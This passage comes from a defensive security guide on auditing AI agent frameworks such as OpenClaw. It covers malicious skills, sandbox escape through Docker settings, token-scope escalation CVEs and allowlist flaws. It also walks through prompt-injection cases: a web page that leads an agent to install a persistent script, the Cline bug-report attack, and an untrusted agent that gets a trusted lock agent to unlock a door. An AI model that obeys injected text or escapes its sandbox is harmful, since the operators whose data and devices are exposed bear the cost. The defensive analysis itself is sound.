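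The later count excluded unpinned package versions and honest mistakes, however dangerous, so the lower figure does not mean that skills became safer between December and January. The method also misses some attacks. Each container ran for at most 60 seconds, so a script that waits longer, or waits for a condition that the test did not create, would look harmless. The 94,093 skills that matched no pattern were never run. The 157 is best read as a minimum, and the 26.1% as the share of skills that deserve a closer look.

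The security company Snyk (2026) counted both kinds of problem in a single audit of 3,984 skills from ClawHub and a marketplace called skills.sh. *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, by Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, reports that 13.4% had at least one critical-level issue and 76 contained a confirmed malicious payload. According to Snyk's technical report, *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), staff confirmed the 76 by hand but did not have time to review everything the scanner flagged. They also counted a skill again when it reappeared under another name or author.

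| Study | Skills examined | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, *Agent Skills in the Wild* | 31,132 | Any of 14 risky patterns, careless or deliberate | 8,126 (26.1%) |
| Snyk, scanner result | 3,984 | At least one critical-level issue | 13.4% |
| Snyk, manual result | 3,984 | Malicious payload confirmed by hand, copies included | 76 (1.9%) |
| Liu and colleagues, *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 | Harmful behaviour at run time, judged intentional | 157 (0.16%) |

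Counts of malicious skills partly reflect how many skills a few people upload. By February 5, 2026, the date of Snyk's audit, the security firm Antiy had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills in the ClawHavoc campaign against ClawHub to twelve accounts, one of which had uploaded 677. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, a single actor was responsible for 54.1% of the 157 skills.

These percentages don't measure an operator's chance of installing a bad skill. Snyk told readers that a skill installed in the past month had a 13% chance of containing a critical flaw, which would be true only if people chose skills at random. The real risk could be lower if people mostly install well-known skills, or higher if attackers push malicious skills up the rankings, as they did during ClawHavoc.

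Scanners also disagree about the same skill. *Context Matters* (2026) compares five of them on skills from skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 19.29% of the skills, but all five agreed on only 33. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) pairs ClawHub's own verdicts with the raw output of three scanners because of this disagreement.

Some of the disagreement comes from behaviour that is normal for a skill but suspicious out of context. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), which documents a library of skills for researchers, reports that scanning rules for data theft systematically flag skills that read their own API key and call their own service. The library's maintainers could not switch off every rule of that kind, because another data-theft warning proved genuine. Similarly, the scanner in *Agent Skills in the Wild* flagged 67.4% of skills for security testing, but manual review of 60 found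 that about two thirds were doing legitimate work.

A scanner is most useful for deciding what to read first. *SkillScreen* (2026) scores each skill's written instructions and sends high-scoring skills to a human reviewer. It cannot detect an attack that exists only in a bundled script, so the code needs a separate check.

### Manifests and runtime checks

A manifest is a file that lists the permissions a skill needs. It doesn't enforce them, so it needs a runtime check that refuses any permission not listed. Pan, Sun and colleagues (2026) built and tested the two together in *SkillGuard*.

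Each entry in a SkillGuard manifest names a capability, such as reading files or posting to the web, and an effect: allow, ask the user, or deny. It can also set constraints, such as keeping file access inside the workspace. SkillGuard uses the framework's hooks to check each tool call before it runs. It translates the call into a capability and looks for a matching entry in the session's policy, which combines the workspace defaults, the manifests of the loaded skills and the user's approvals. If the user allows an action for the whole session, the original constraints still apply.

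Shell commands need an extra step because permission to run a command reveals little about what the command will do. A small read-only agent examines the command and any script it refers to, and lists the capabilities they need. SkillGuard checks that list against the policy too, and blocks the command if the analysis fails. In one test, an attacker had added a "backup" step to a document-editing skill, and its script uploaded the document to an outside server. The manifest allowed the skill to read files but not to post to the web, so SkillGuard blocked the script.

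Pan and colleagues tested 50 skills from a public benchmark, each in a safe version and in versions containing a malicious instruction. The attacks were either "contextual", meaning they blended into the skill's normal work, or "obvious". They ran every case on the agents Gemini CLI, Codex CLI and Claude Code.

| Outcome | Without SkillGuard | With SkillGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual attacks that succeeded | 53 of 150 (35.3%) | 31 of 150 (20.7%) |
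| Obvious attacks that succeeded | 55 of 150 (36.7%) | 27 of 150 (18.0%) |
| Legitimate tasks completed | 108 of 124 (87.1%) | 100 of 124 (80.6%) |

SkillGuard also used 24.7% more tokens on average. Its results varied widely by agent. On Codex CLI, successful contextual attacks fell from 12 to 3 out of 50, but completed tasks fell from 40 to 32 out of 41, which accounts for the entire drop in completed tasks across the three agents. Gemini CLI completed as many tasks as before, but 27 of 50 contextual attacks still succeeded. Claude Code had let through only two contextual attacks without SkillGuard, partly because it often refused or asked for confirmation and partly because it finished fewer of the tasks. All three agents ran small models, so the rates measured without SkillGuard may not apply to larger ones.

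Two kinds of attack still get through. The first uses permissions the skill legitimately has. In one example, an injected instruction told an email skill to forward every incoming message to an outside address, and the manifest already allowed the skill to send email. Limiting the permitted recipients or hosts would stop this. The second kind changes only content. An injected instruction told a document skill to replace politically sensitive words, which required only reading and writing the file. No permission rule can distinguish that edit from the one the user wanted, so someone has to compare the result with the request.

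The experiment may have understated how well SkillGuard protects users, because it approved every request for a permission that the manifest declared. Pan and colleagues point out that a real user might refuse some of those requests. It is unclear how often people would refuse, though. The researchers put about three quarters of the permissions that real skills need in the two riskiest levels for which a user might expect a prompt, and people who see prompts all day stop reading them.

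The setup was generous in another way, because two of the researchers wrote the manifests by hand from the safe version of each skill. On a public marketplace the author would write the manifest, and a malicious author would declare web access from the start. The results therefore apply to a good skill that someone has tampered with, and much less to one that was always malicious. To protect against an always-malicious skill, the reviewer has to write the manifest or cut the author's version down to what the skill's function requires.

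### Sandboxes and their settings

SkillGuard has to read a script and predict what it will do. Process isolation needs no prediction because it blocks access to whatever the script should not reach. A container gives a process its own restricted view of the files, the network and other processes. The weather script's container would hold the skill's folder and nothing from the operator's home directory. It would inherit no keys and could connect to only one server.

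The manifest and the container depend on each other. Li and colleagues observe that nobody can judge whether a sandbox is tight enough unless the skill has to state what it needs. A manifest supplies that statement, and the container can enforce it even if the script hides its behaviour. A container protects less against a skill that needs wide access to files, such as one that reorganises documents. It also doesn't restrict the skill's written instructions, which can still direct the agent to use its email tool outside the container. OWASP recommends running each skill in its own isolated process, which also keeps one skill away from another's files.

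How strictly a container limits a skill depends on the settings used to create it. OpenClaw runs its sandbox in Docker, which has settings for bind mounts (folders on the host that the container can see), network access, and security profiles that restrict what a process may ask of the operating system. Suwansathit and colleagues found that OpenClaw passed these settings to Docker without checking them, on the assumption that the operator had written them. They could instead come from a malicious plugin, a tampered configuration file or an agent session with write access to the configuration.

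One setting could mount the Docker socket, which programs use to control Docker, inside the sandbox. A process there could then use the socket to start another container with the host's entire disk attached, and so escape the sandbox. Other settings could put the container on the host's network or turn off the security profiles. In each case the sandbox would still start normally, so a reviewer who checked only whether sandboxing was on would record a pass.

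OpenClaw's developers fixed the flaw with a new 208-line module that validates the settings before Docker receives them. It refuses to mount the control socket, a list of system folders, or any parent folder that would expose them, and it resolves links that disguise a path. This closes the escape that the researchers described, but the module still relies on a list of forbidden paths, and the published list omits users' ordinary home folders, where private keys are often stored. A short list of permitted mounts, kept in a file that neither the agent nor any skill can change, would be safer. To verify the restrictions, the reviewer should start a sandboxed session and inspect the running container's mounts, network mode and security profiles, since the configuration file shows only the requested settings.

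### A checklist for installed skills

OWASP rates malicious skills and compromised supply chains as critical risks. It rates excessive privileges, false metadata, unsafe parsing of skill files and weak isolation as high risks. It rates unverified updates, poor scanning, missing governance and reuse across platforms as medium risks. Unsafe parsing deserves its own check because some parsers for YAML, the format of a skill's header, can run code while reading a file, which can happen before anyone uses the skill.

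The document is version 0.5, and its mitigations are more reliable than its statistics. For example, it gives 13.4% as the share of skills with critical issues that simple pattern matching missed, but Snyk's researchers give that figure as the share of all skills that had a critical issue.

The checks below follow a skill from installation to removal. The reviewer should run them on a test machine with dummy files and fake credentials.

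| Check | Sign of a flaw | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| List every active skill with its folder, author, version and hash | A skill nobody installed, or a workspace copy that replaces a built-in one | Remove it and restrict who can write to skill folders |
| Find out which parser reads the skill's header | The parser can create objects or run code | Switch to a safe parser and reject unknown fields |
| Read the header, the body and every referenced file, with comments and invisible characters displayed | Instructions unrelated to the stated purpose | Reject the skill |
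| Trace each installation step to its source | A program that only the skill's author vouches for | Get it from its official publisher or reject the skill |
| List outside instructions and software packages | Content that can change after the review | Keep a reviewed copy and fix package versions by hash |
| Scan both the text and the scripts | A warning that the skill's function does not explain | Read the code concerned; do not treat a clean scan as approval |
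| Compare the manifest with the skill author's row in the table | A permission the function does not need, or one with no limit on destination | Rewrite the manifest |
| Run a harmless skill that exceeds its own declaration | The action succeeds | Add a runtime check that denies undeclared actions |
| Run the skill's script and record the files it opens and the machines it contacts | Access outside the skill author's row | Isolate the script |
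| Inspect the running container | Unexpected mounts, the host's network or disabled security profiles | Validate the settings and store them out of the agent's reach |
| Change one harmless word in SKILL.md after approval | The framework loads the new version without asking | Tie approval to a hash and turn off automatic reloading |
| Remove the skill, then compare memory, instruction and configuration files with copies made before installation | Changes that remain | Restore the copies and make those files read-only to skills |

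## Checking roles, scopes and sender identity

A sandbox around the weather skill does not restrict a person or program that talks to the gateway directly. If the gateway gives such a caller too much authority, the caller doesn't need to mislead the model. The reviewer therefore also has to check what each connected program may do and how the framework identifies who sent a message.

In OpenClaw, a program connects in one role, such as operator or node, and its token carries scopes within that role. These scopes limit which commands the program can send to the gateway and are separate from the OAuth scopes that a mail provider enforces. The `operator.pairing` scope lets a program manage the devices that connect, and `operator.admin` gives it full control of the gateway.

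### The rule for minting tokens

Suppose the operator sets up a tablet to approve new devices and gives it a token with only the pairing scope. The operator's desktop computer is approved for operator.admin. Before version 2026.3.11, a program holding the tablet's token could ask the gateway to rotate (replace) the desktop's token and request operator.admin for the new one, and the gateway would issue it.

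This flaw is CVE-2026-32922. GitLab's *GHSA-4jpw-hj22-2xmc* (2026) rates it 9.9 out of 10 under version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), and the US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-32922* (2026) lists 9.4 under version 4.0. With the new token, a caller could take over the gateway and run commands on connected machines that accept them.

Three sets show what went wrong:

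- R, the scopes requested for the new token
- C, the scopes the caller holds
- D, the scopes approved for the target device

According to Corgea's *OpenClaw*, a copy of the project's advisory, the gateway compared the request only with the device's approved scopes:

R ⊆ D

The correct rule also limits the request to what the caller holds:

R ⊆ C ∩ D

In the example, C = {pairing}, D = {pairing, admin} and R = {admin}. R is a subset of D, so the old check passed. But C ∩ D = {pairing}, which does not contain admin, so the correct rule rejects the request.

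Checking the requested scopes against the caller's own scopes stops callers from granting authority they don't have. Checking them against the scopes approved for the device prevents a different mistake, in which an administrator rotates a kitchen display's token and gives it scopes that nobody approved for that display. A framework that checks only the caller's scopes would allow this.

The scope sets being compared must contain everything a token permits, because some scopes include others. OpenClaw's test issues a pairing-only token to a device whose record lists only operator.admin. A literal comparison of scope names would reject the token, even though an administrator can do everything the pairing scope allows.

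OpenClaw's *fix(gateway): enforce caller-scope subsetting in device.token.rotate* added the missing comparison between requested scopes and the caller's scopes in version 2026.3.11. If a request omits the list of scopes, the new code compares the scopes of the device's existing token with the caller's, so omitting the list doesn't avoid the check. An accompanying test requests operator.admin with a pairing-only token. It checks that the gateway refuses the request, then reads the stored record to confirm that the token still has only the pairing scope. Reading the record is worth copying in a review, since a gateway could change the record and then return an error.

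The score of 9.9 is for an attacker who already has a token with low privileges. If one person owns every device and all of them have administrator rights, nobody holds such a token. The flaw matters much more to a team that has given some members or programs only the pairing scope.

### The same omission on other routes

The March fix covered one command. Over the following weeks, OpenClaw's maintainers fixed related mistakes on other routes to the same authority.

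| Route | What the gateway failed to check | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| Rotate a device's token | Whether the caller held the requested scopes | 2026.3.11 |
| Approve a pending device | Whether the approver held the requested scopes | 2026.3.22 |
| Approve a device with the /pair approve command | The same, because the command did not pass on the caller's scopes | 2026.3.28 |
| Rotate a token into another role | Whether the device had approval for that role | 2026.4.8 |
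| Pair a device again with an empty list of scopes | Whether the caller held the scopes the device would keep | 2026.4.25 |
| Create a pairing code from a chat | Whether the sender was an owner or held the admin or pairing scope | 2026.5.4 |

In the second case, described in Averlon's *GHSA-hf68-49fm-59cq*, the fix made the approval function compare the requested scopes with the approver's. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-33579* (2026), after about a week of further releases the /pair approve command still called that function without the caller's scopes, which reopened the escalation. A shared check protects every route only if it rejects calls that omit required information.

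A request for no scopes always satisfies R ⊆ C ∩ D, because the empty set is a subset of every set. This is harmless if the device then receives no scopes, but OpenClaw can treat a repeat pairing request without scopes as a request to keep the old ones. *CVE-2026-53852* (2026), in the open vulnerability database OSV, describes how such a request skipped the check and could restore wider scopes than intended. The remedy is to work out which scopes the device will actually receive and check those instead. The severity was low, at 2.3 under CVSS 4.0.

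According to OSV's *CVE-2026-42422* (2026), rotation could issue tokens for roles that had never been approved, because it did not check the role against what the device was approved for.

OpenClaw's current rules are stricter than the formula. A paired device without operator.admin can see and manage only its own entry, so the tablet could not rotate the desktop's token. When a paired device asks for wider scopes, OpenClaw keeps the existing approval and creates a new request for someone to decide. Approving a node always requires operator.admin.

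### Devices that nobody has approved

The minting rule depends on an accurate value for D. In CVE-2026-32042, the gateway accepted a device that had no approved scopes at all.

OpenClaw can authenticate programs with a shared secret, which is a single token or password for the whole gateway. A program can also present a device identity, which it signs with a key it generated itself. The signature proves that the program holds the key, but not that the operator approved the device, since anyone can generate a key. Operators give that approval through pairing.

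According to OSV's *CVE-2026-32042* (2026), a caller with the shared secret could present a new, unpaired identity and assign itself scopes up to operator.admin. For an unpaired device, D is empty, so C ∩ D is also empty, and the gateway should have granted no scopes until someone approved the pairing. The flaw affected versions 2026.2.22 to 2026.2.24. Version 2026.2.25 requires pairing for operator devices that connect with the shared secret.

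The fix exempted some existing ways of connecting through the control interface, including through a trusted proxy. A reviewer should test each exemption separately. The flaw described earlier, in which clients behind an authenticating proxy declared their own scopes, remained until version 2026.3.31.

The CVE record rates the flaw's severity at 8.7 under CVSS 4.0, with a high impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability. The project's own advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-553v-f69r-656j* (2026), rates it 5.3 under the same version and lists only a low impact on integrity. OpenClaw's trust model treats people who authenticate to the gateway as trusted, which may explain the lower score. The risk in a particular deployment depends on who has the secret. An operator who uses it only on a personal laptop faces little risk, but if the operator has put it in a script or shared it with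 a team, everyone who has it can become an administrator.

### Allowlists that match changeable names

Most people who talk to an agent use a messaging platform and never connect to the gateway directly. The main control on their access is the channel adapter's allowlist, whose reliability depends on which sender detail it compares.

Suwansathit and colleagues found that OpenClaw's Telegram adapter accepted either an account's permanent number or its username when checking the allowlist. A Telegram username is optional, and its owner can change it or give it up. If the operator has allowed someone by username and that person gives it up, the next person to register it also takes their place on the allowlist.

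Each Nextcloud Talk user has a permanent ID and a display name that the user can change at will. OpenClaw checked both against the same allowlist. Even if an operator correctly entered the permanent ID "alice", any other user could get in by changing their display name to "alice". Reading the configuration would not reveal this flaw, because it was in the adapter's comparison.

Suwansathit and colleagues attribute 13 of the 35 channel adapter advisories in their February 2026 data to this cause. Besides Telegram and Nextcloud Talk, the flaws affected Google Chat, Feishu, Discord, Matrix, iMessage and others. By mid-April there were 119 channel advisories, so more than 13 may share this cause.

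The mistake recurred because developers wrote each adapter separately and had no common function for identifying a sender. Automated tests didn't catch it. The developers had treated allowing group messages by username as a feature, and one Telegram test confirmed that a username on the allowlist let a group message through until the fix reversed the test's expected result.

The fix for both platforms was mostly to delete code. The adapters now compare only the permanent identifier. A repair tool converts old Telegram entries by looking up the numeric ID for each username. This lets existing contacts keep their access, but the tool can only find the account that holds the username now. If a stranger has already taken the name, the tool will record the stranger's permanent ID, so the operator should confirm each converted entry with the person concerned.

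OpenClaw's *fix(security): make allowFrom id-only by default with dangerous name opt-in* extended the policy to other channels and put name matching behind a setting labelled "dangerous". The mistake still came back, and OpenClaw fixed it for Slack display names in version 2026.5.3, according to OSV's *GHSA-c29c-2q9c-pc86*, and for Discord in version 2026.5.7, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-53849* (2026). OpenClaw's security audit command warns about allowlists based on names, email addresses or tags on several platforms, but finding a Nextcloud-style flaw requires a test with a real message.

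The framework also has to check that a permanent identifier came from the platform. Many platforms deliver messages by webhook, a web request to an address that the framework exposes. If the adapter doesn't verify the platform's signature, anyone who finds the address can send a forged message with the sister's correct ID. Suwansathit and colleagues count ten advisories for missing or inconsistent verification, some caused by exceptions for requests that came through a local proxy. The fixes require a valid signature on every request.

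Corgea reports that, before version 2026.5.4, a sender who was allowed to chat but was not an owner could create a pairing code if the device-pairing plug-in was on. The sender could then use the code to enrol a device with operator or node capabilities. Somebody who had got onto the allowlist by changing a name could therefore have obtained a persistent credential for the gateway. Correcting the allowlist would not have removed the device, so the reviewer should also inspect the list of paired devices.

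### Dialogflow CX, ChatGPT and Paperclip

In July and August 2026, researchers published failures similar to OpenClaw's in two commercial services and another open-source project.

Dialogflow CX is Google's service for building customer-service chatbots. Developers can add pieces of Python called Code Blocks to an agent's instructions. *Rogue Agent* (2026), by the security company Varonis, reports that all agents with Code Blocks in one Google Cloud project shared a runtime, and that the runtime's program file was writable. A person with permission to edit one agent could use a Code Block to replace that file, and the replacement would then run for the other agents too. It could read their conversations and send users false requests for passwords.

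Google let customers limit the edit permission to a single agent, but nothing enforced that limit once the agent's code ran. Google did not isolate agents from one another or write-protect the file they shared. Restoring the original Code Block in the console did not undo the overwrite, and Google's logs did not record it. Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025, and Google released a first fix in April 2026 and a complete one in June.

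The Hacker News (2026) notes that the attacker needed edit rights first, so the realistic attackers are insiders and people who have taken over a developer's account. Neither Google nor Varonis knows of any real attack. The flaw has no CVE number, so a CVE search would not find it.

Two other Dialogflow CX flaws had a similar effect. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-12952* (2025) describes one in which someone who could edit an agent's webhooks could gain authority over the whole project. Google fixed it in February 2025. In the other, the service failed to check authorisation when a user imported a playbook, an agent's set of instructions. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-48647* (2026), this could lead to a takeover of the project, and Google fixed it on March 15, 2026.

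The ChatGPT flaw let an outsider act with a logged-in user's authority. OpenAI's workspace agent builder creates agents from plain-language descriptions. Zenity Labs, a security research group, found that a link could contain such a description, and that the builder acted on it as soon as a logged-in user opened the link. Web developers call this cross-site request forgery, in which another site or message causes the user's browser to send a request the user did not intend. Services usually defend against it by requiring proof that the request began on their own page, or the user's confirmation, before making any change.

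A link could start OpenAI's agent builder without the user's confirmation, and text alone could change the new agent's security settings. The text could connect the agent to accounts the user had already linked, turn off its approval prompts, and schedule it to run every few minutes. The victim needed access to the builder and at least one linked account. Zenity Labs reported the problem on June 4, 2026, and OpenAI fixed it four days later. A reviewer of any similar builder should check for both flaws.

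Paperclip is an open-source system that organises AI agents into "companies" and assigns them work. *Breaking the Paperclip* (Layani, 2026) describes three flaws that the security company Oasis found in it. The most serious, CVE-2026-41679, has the maximum CVSS score of 10.0. By default, anyone could register without verifying an email address. New users could request a long-lived key for the command-line program and approve the request themselves. Creating a company directly required administrator rights, but importing one required only this key. An imported company could contain an agent set to run a command on the server.

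The two routes did the same thing but applied different checks, much as OpenClaw's approval routes did. Paperclip's developers now require administrator rights to import a new company too. They left open registration in place, so operators who don't need it should turn it off.

The second Paperclip flaw was that several routes lacked access checks. Layani traces it to how the server handled requests without credentials. The server labelled the caller as nobody and continued, relying on each route to reject the request, so any route whose developer forgot the check was open. One of them returned a company's data to anyone who knew the identifier of a particular run. Refusing all requests by default, with a short list of public exceptions, prevents this kind of flaw.

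The third flaw affected the local mode for developers, in which Paperclip treated every request from the same machine as coming from an administrator. An attacker could exploit this by changing the address that a web page's domain name pointed to, so that a visitor's browser sent the page's requests to the local service. The server did not check which hostname each request was for. *Paperclip AI Flaws Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Commands* (Mascellino, 2026) lists version 0.3.1 as the fix for this flaw and 2026.416.0 as the fix for the other two.

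| System | Missing check | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogflow CX | Isolation between agents that shared a writable runtime | Fixed by June 2026 |
| ChatGPT's workspace agent builder | Proof that the user intended the request | Fixed June 8, 2026 |
| Paperclip, company import | Administrator rights, as for direct creation | Fixed in 2026.416.0 |
| Paperclip, open routes | Credentials or membership of the company | Fixed in 2026.416.0 |
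| Paperclip, local mode | The hostname in the request | Fixed in 0.3.1 |

GCVE's *CVE-2026-41679* (2026) includes an August 17 report from the EU's network of incident response teams that attackers had exploited the import flaw, with a stated confidence of 75%. The fix had been available since April. One field in the record lists only versions before 2026.410.0 as affected, but the description gives 2026.416.0 as the first safe version. A scanner that reads only the affected-versions field could pass a vulnerable installation, so the reviewer should check for 2026.416.0.

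In both Dialogflow and Paperclip, anyone who could change an agent's settings could effectively run code. The reviewer should therefore add everyone who can edit or import an agent to the table of parties and resources. If an agent's settings can contain a command or script, the reviewer should mark those people in the shell column, whatever the framework calls their permission.

### Four tests of the framework's access control

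The reviewer should run these tests on a separate installation with dummy accounts. Each test needs a control case, a permitted request that succeeds, because a misconfigured gateway that refuses every request would otherwise appear secure.

The first test is to request a token with a wider scope than the caller holds. The cases below cover both parts of the minting rule. The reviewer should repeat them through every route that can issue or approve a token, including chat commands.

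| Caller's scopes | Device's approval | Request | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing | Admin | Pairing | Token with the pairing scope |
| Pairing | Admin | Admin | Refusal |
| Admin | Pairing | Admin | Refusal, or a new request for approval |
| Pairing | None | Admin | Refusal until someone approves the device |
| Pairing | Admin | Empty or missing list | Nothing wider than pairing |
| Admin | Operator role only | Node role | Refusal, or a new request for approval |

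On current OpenClaw versions, the control case may also fail if the caller and the target are different devices, so the reviewer should use a pairing-only token for the same device. After each refusal, the reviewer should read the stored token record and try the old token again.

To test sender identity, the reviewer puts one dummy account on the allowlist and gives a second account the same display name. A message from the second account should get a refusal or a pairing code. Where usernames are unique, the first account must release its username before the second can claim it. The reviewer then renames the first account and sends another message from it. If the framework compares permanent identifiers, that message still gets through.

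To find routes that don't check credentials, the reviewer lists every route the server offers, from the source code if possible, and calls each one without credentials. Only routes the operator has deliberately made public should accept these calls. The reviewer then repeats the calls with a valid account from another team or company, which catches routes that check for a login but not for membership. The reviewer tests webhooks with an unsigned request and local services with a request that has the wrong hostname. If the framework has a web interface, the reviewer should open a link to it from an outside site while logged in and confirm that nothing changes before the user agrees.

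The last test needs two agents and an account that may edit only the first. The reviewer gives the first agent a harmless script that writes a marker file wherever the runtime permits, then runs the second agent and looks for the marker. If it is there, the two agents share writable storage, and the reviewer should check whether that storage holds any program files. The reviewer then restores the first agent's original settings and runs both agents again. If the marker survives, the settings page does not reflect everything in the runtime. The audit log should contain the edit, the account that made it and the restoration. Finally, the reviewer exports the edited agent and tries to import it with an account that isn't allowed to create agents.

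## Checking that the user authorised each action

A gateway can pass all four of those tests and still let an agent follow instructions in a meeting invitation to forward the operator's mail, because access checks do not establish whether the operator wanted that email sent.

To check that the user authorised an action, the reviewer has to find out whose words led to it. In a test session with dummy accounts, the reviewer traces each tool call that sends, changes or runs something to the text in the context window that proposed it, then traces the call's arguments, which may have a different author. The action was unauthorised if the table of parties and resources shows that either author has no authority over the resource.

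Ji and colleagues showed why a tool call's arguments need a separate check when they attacked CaMeL, a defence that uses two models. One model plans the sequence of tool calls from the user's request alone, and the other processes outside text but cannot change the plan. In the attack, a homeowner asked the agent to give a daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. CaMeL correctly planned to read the message and then grant access. But an attacker had added text to the message that substituted another ID, so the agent took the action the homeowner had authorised but gave access to the attacker instead of the daughter.

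An attacker who gains the use of an agent's permissions can keep it after the session ends, as with text saved to memory. HiddenLayer's *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw* describes a test in which a user asked OpenClaw to summarise a web page. Text on the page led the model to download and run a script, without a sandbox or a request for approval. The script added instructions to a file that OpenClaw copies into the system prompt of every new session. Removing shell access from sessions that read web pages would have prevented the script from running and adding those instructions.

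### The Cline incident

Cline is an open-source coding agent. Its developers used a language model to sort bug reports filed on their GitHub repository. Each new report started an automated job that put the report's title into the model's prompt and gave the model several tools, including a shell. Anyone with a GitHub account could therefore put text into the prompt of a model that could run commands.

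The security researcher Adnan Khan published the flaw on February 9, 2026, and explained how an attacker could use a bug report to reach Cline's users. The sorting job shared a build cache with the job that published new versions of Cline, which held the publishing credentials. Code running in the sorting job could leave altered files in the cache, and the publishing job would later use them. Cline's developers removed the sorting job the same day and replaced credentials, but left an exposed one active.

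On February 17, somebody used a publishing token to release an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. This version installed OpenClaw on the computers of people who updated. People downloaded it roughly 4,000 times in the approximately eight hours it was available.

No single permission in this chain allowed a stranger to publish software. The stranger's authority grew at each step because a boundary was missing.

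| Missing boundary | Check that finds it | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Between people who report bugs and people who direct the agent | List who can start the job and which of their words reach the prompt | Treat a run started by an outsider as having only the outsider's authority |
| Between sorting reports and running commands | Compare the job's tools with what the task needs | Leave only tools for reading a report and adding a label |
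| Between the sorting job and the publishing job | List all storage that one job can write and the other reads | Build releases without a shared cache |
| Between old credentials and new ones | Try each old credential after replacing it | Issue a short-lived credential for each release |

Telling the model to ignore instructions in bug reports would not have added any of these boundaries, but removing the shell would have blocked this route even if the model had tried to follow those instructions.

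### The attacks of July 2026

Borrowed authority does not always start with text on a page. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, describes four findings that research teams published within about ten days in July 2026:

- a browser extension that forged a user's click
- an email that planted text in an agent's memory
- a poisoned model
- connectors, which link an agent to outside services, that changed after the user had approved them

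The reviewer needs a different test for each. For the planted memory, the reviewer sends a harmless email, starts a new session and looks for the email's text among the agent's stored memories. For the connectors, the reviewer changes a tool's description after approval and checks whether the framework requests approval again. A poisoned model is harder to find by tracing, because the context window may contain no text that explains the action. The reviewer can only check where the model came from and restrict what it can do.

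The forged click involved Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension. In April, the security company LayerX had found that another extension could send Claude arbitrary instructions through Anthropic's own website. Anthropic responded in May by limiting outside callers to nine fixed tasks. Three of these read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar.

The Hacker News (2026) reports that Claude for Chrome still starts one of the nine tasks when it detects a click on a particular element of the page. It does not check the browser's record of whether a person or a script made the click, so another extension with access to that page can start the task. Manifold Security, which found the flaw, rates it 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode, where the user still has to approve the task, and 9.6 if the user has turned on "Act without asking". Manifold's fix is one line that rejects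 clicks made by scripts.

Manifold also found that the extension's side panel could start with its permission checks off if its URL contained a certain setting. Only the extension could create that URL, so a remote attacker would need another bug to exploit this. It would be safer for the panel to always start in the mode that asks for permission.

Anthropic closed the click report because an earlier report covered the underlying problem, and closed the other report as informative. The Hacker News unpacked the current version, 1.0.80, and found both mechanisms still present, with no fix available as of July 14. In September, Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* that malicious extensions could also manipulate the browser agents in Chrome, Edge, Comet and Opera Neon.

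### Recording where each message came from

Tracing an action requires a record of who wrote each message. Model providers' interfaces give each message a role, such as "user" for the person making requests. OpenClaw gave the "user" role to messages from both the operator and other agents, so the role no longer distinguished between them.

OpenClaw sessions can message each other through a tool called `sessions_send`. According to GitHub's *OpenClaw inter-session prompts could be treated as direct user instructions* (2026), versions up to 2026.2.12 stored these messages with the role "user" and no record of their origin. An agent misled by a web page could therefore pass an instruction to a second agent, which would receive it as if the operator had typed it. Anyone who later read the transcript would also have thought the operator had typed it. GitHub rates the flaw as high severity.

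OpenClaw version 2026.2.13 added a separate provenance field, which records where a message came from. A message from another session still has the role "user", because model providers expect it, but the new field identifies it as `inter_session`. The developers updated the code that reads transcripts and saves memories to use this field, and added a visible marker to such messages in the context window.

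Like any label in the context window, the marker works only if the model acts on it. Code can use the field that records the origin to refuse a tool call, but the field blocks nothing unless code checks it. OpenClaw allows messages between agents by default. An operator who doesn't need them can turn them off or restrict them to named pairs of agents.

An agent framework needs to record correctly where text came from, whichever path it takes into the context window. In April 2026, GitLab's *GHSA-gfmx-pph7-g46x* (2026) described a second flaw of this kind, in which OpenClaw placed output from less trusted background tasks into trusted system messages. OpenClaw also failed to lower the trust level of one type of completed command. In a later turn, the agent could then treat an outsider's text in that output as coming from the framework.

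To check that the framework records where text came from, the reviewer sends the agent a harmless, uniquely worded sentence by every route, including another agent, a background command, a retrieved document and a scheduled job. The stored record of each message should include its true source. The reviewer then restarts the session, has the agent summarise the conversation and save a memory, and checks the records again, because a framework can lose the source when it rewrites the text.

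### SEAgent's labels, graph and rules

SEAgent, the defence from Ji and colleagues, traces the flow of information while the agent works and can block a call before it runs. It requires labels on everything involved. Each tool has five:

| Label | Possible values |
|---|---|
| What the tool acts on | Local, external or physical |
| Type of action | Read, write or execute |
| Sensitivity | Low, moderate or high |
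| Integrity of its results | Trusted or unfiltered |
| Privacy of its results | General or personal |

Agents have an integrity label, and databases of retrieved documents have labels for integrity and privacy.

For each request, SEAgent builds a graph that starts with an arrow from the user to the agent. When the agent calls a tool, SEAgent adds an arrow from the agent to the tool, and when the tool returns a result, it adds one back. Retrieved documents and messages between agents add arrows too. Before a tool runs, SEAgent compares the graph with a set of rules. Each rule gives a path, a condition on the labels, and whether to allow the call, deny it or ask the user.

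The main rule against injected text is:

- **Path:** tool A → … → tool B
- **Condition:** A is external and unfiltered, B writes or executes, and B's sensitivity is moderate or high
- **Outcome:** deny

Suppose the operator labels the calendar tool external and unfiltered, because strangers can write invitations, and labels the mail tool as a highly sensitive write tool. The path from calendar to assistant to mail then matches the rule, and SEAgent blocks the forwarded mail. No language model evaluates the rule, so an attacker can't change the result with persuasive text.

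Another rule blocks the flow of highly sensitive personal data into the email tool. The remaining two block any path from an unfiltered document or an unverified agent to a tool above low sensitivity, even if the path runs through other agents. Ji and colleagues demonstrated the last rule with a search agent from an outside supplier. It had no tool for unlocking doors, but whenever the user searched the web, it asked a trusted smart-lock agent to unlock the front door. Without SEAgent, the lock agent complied, which made it a confused deputy. With SEAgent, the path from the unverified agent to the unlocking tool matched the rule, and the door stayed locked.

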